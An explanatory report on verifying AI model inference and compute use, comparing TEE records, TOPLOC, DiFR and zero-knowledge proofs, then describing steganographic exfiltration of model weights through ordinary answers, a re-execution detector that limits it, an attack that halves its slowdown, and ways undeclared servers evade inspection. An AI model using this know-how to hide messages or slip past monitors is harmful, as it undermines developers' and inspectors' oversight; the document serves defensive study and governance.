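*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method in which the provider commits to all its intermediate values and the verifier asks to see only those along one path through the network. Proving takes milliseconds and verifying takes about 12 milliseconds, but a small sample could miss a change that affects only a few values. Each proof is also about 3.4 MB and reveals the weights on its path. If half of each proof were weights, about 8,000 proofs that covered different weights would expose an entire 7-billion-parameter model.

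| Evidence | Who must have the weights | Largest model tested | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed TEE record | The TEE | 8 billion parameters | 48 times the GPU price in the prototype | Accepts a false record if someone steals a signing key |
| TOPLOC | Provider and verifier | 70 billion | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one pass by the verifier | Misses text that a cheaper model wrote |
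| Token-DiFR | Provider and verifier | 30 billion | One pass by the verifier | Misses some small changes on mixed hardware |
| Activation-DiFR | Provider and verifier | 30 billion | Up to 30 bytes per token, and one pass by the verifier | Does not check how the provider chose tokens |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Provider | 13 billion for zkLLM, more for FlashProve | About 0.4 seconds per token for zkLLM | Negligible if the cryptography holds |

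A signed record from a TEE is the practical choice today for a customer who cannot see the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip maker, and their overhead is falling quickly, but they still slow inference far more than confidential mode does. A provider could use them for a few important answers or for random checks.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Re-execution can also help detect theft. An attacker who controls the inference server could hide the weights in normal-looking answers by choosing words according to a code, a technique called steganography. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect and decode the answers. If the attacker could choose freely from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token would carry about 17 bits.

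Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking whether the model would really have chosen those tokens. The system works as follows:

1. A server outside the attacker's control logs every prompt, answer and random seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample and runs each prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model.
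3. It uses the recorded seed to work out which tokens an honest server could have chosen at each position, allowing for rounding.
4. It flags tokens outside that set, and the security team investigates.

An attacker who wants to avoid attention can use only tokens that the verifier would accept. If A_t is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, the hidden message can contain at most:

log₂|A_1| + log₂|A_2| + log₂|A_3| + ... bits

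A position can carry information only if more than one token is acceptable there, and two acceptable tokens allow one bit. In the experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token. If each of those had two, 1,000 tokens could carry about 20 bits instead of 17,000.

The measured limit is looser because the detector is imperfect. The researchers tested models of 3 to 30 billion parameters with 500 prompts. On the largest model, they limited the leak to less than 0.5% of the maximum. This makes the theft more than 200 times slower, so leaking a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to each token, the security team for a service that produces 10,000 tokens a second would face 100 false flags a second at the higher rate and one at the lower. *Adversarial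 Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can use specially chosen prompts to reduce the slowdown from 200 times to about 100.

At the original limit, leaking the developer's 140 GB of weights would take about 22 years, rather than the 40 days in the earlier example. But if the inference program has not erased the 256-bit data key, the key could leak in about 3,000 tokens, because half a per cent of 17 bits is 0.085 bits per token.

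Rinberg and colleagues assume that the log is complete, that the verification server is honest, that the attacker can't predict which answers the server will check, and that no side channel exists. Their system detects theft but doesn't prevent it unless the provider holds back each answer until it passes the check. Because the verification server needs a copy of the weights, the developer has to protect that machine too. The researchers suggest running it in a TEE or keeping it almost entirely disconnected from the network.

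### Jobs that leave no record

It is hard to prove that a log is complete. Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that a company has not trained a model above an agreed size. The company declares 1,000 servers and hands over validly signed records of every job they ran. It also has 200 undeclared servers in another building, which produce no records. Nothing in the signed records reveals that these servers exist.

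Numbering the records within one TEE, and including in each a hash of the one before it, means that deleting a record from the middle of the sequence leaves a visible break. But the company can start another CVM with a new sequence, or restart a declared server with confidential mode off and run a job that produces no signed record. To detect this, the inspector has to know how many sequences there should be and what each server was doing between sequences.

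The inspector could compare the records with what the hardware can do. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second could produce 864 million a day. If its records account for only 600 million, it was idle or doing something else for part of the day, and its electricity use might indicate which. Finding undeclared servers requires evidence from outside the attestation system, such as chip sales, power bills and visits to buildings.

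Confidential computing makes it harder to verify what was computed. The features that stop a cloud company from reading a law firm's contracts also stop it from seeing whether a customer is summarising contracts or training a forbidden model. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, which an inspector might otherwise use to estimate the kind of work the GPU is doing. Even with the operator's full cooperation, an inspector would still find the memory encrypted.

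The inspector and the company could agree in advance on a program that reports a few facts from inside the TEE, such as the model's hash and the amount of arithmetic in each job. The inspector would need to examine the program, and the company would want it to report as little as possible, since even a count of operations can reveal something about a model's size. The program would also have to run on every server, so the inspector would again need to know where the servers are.
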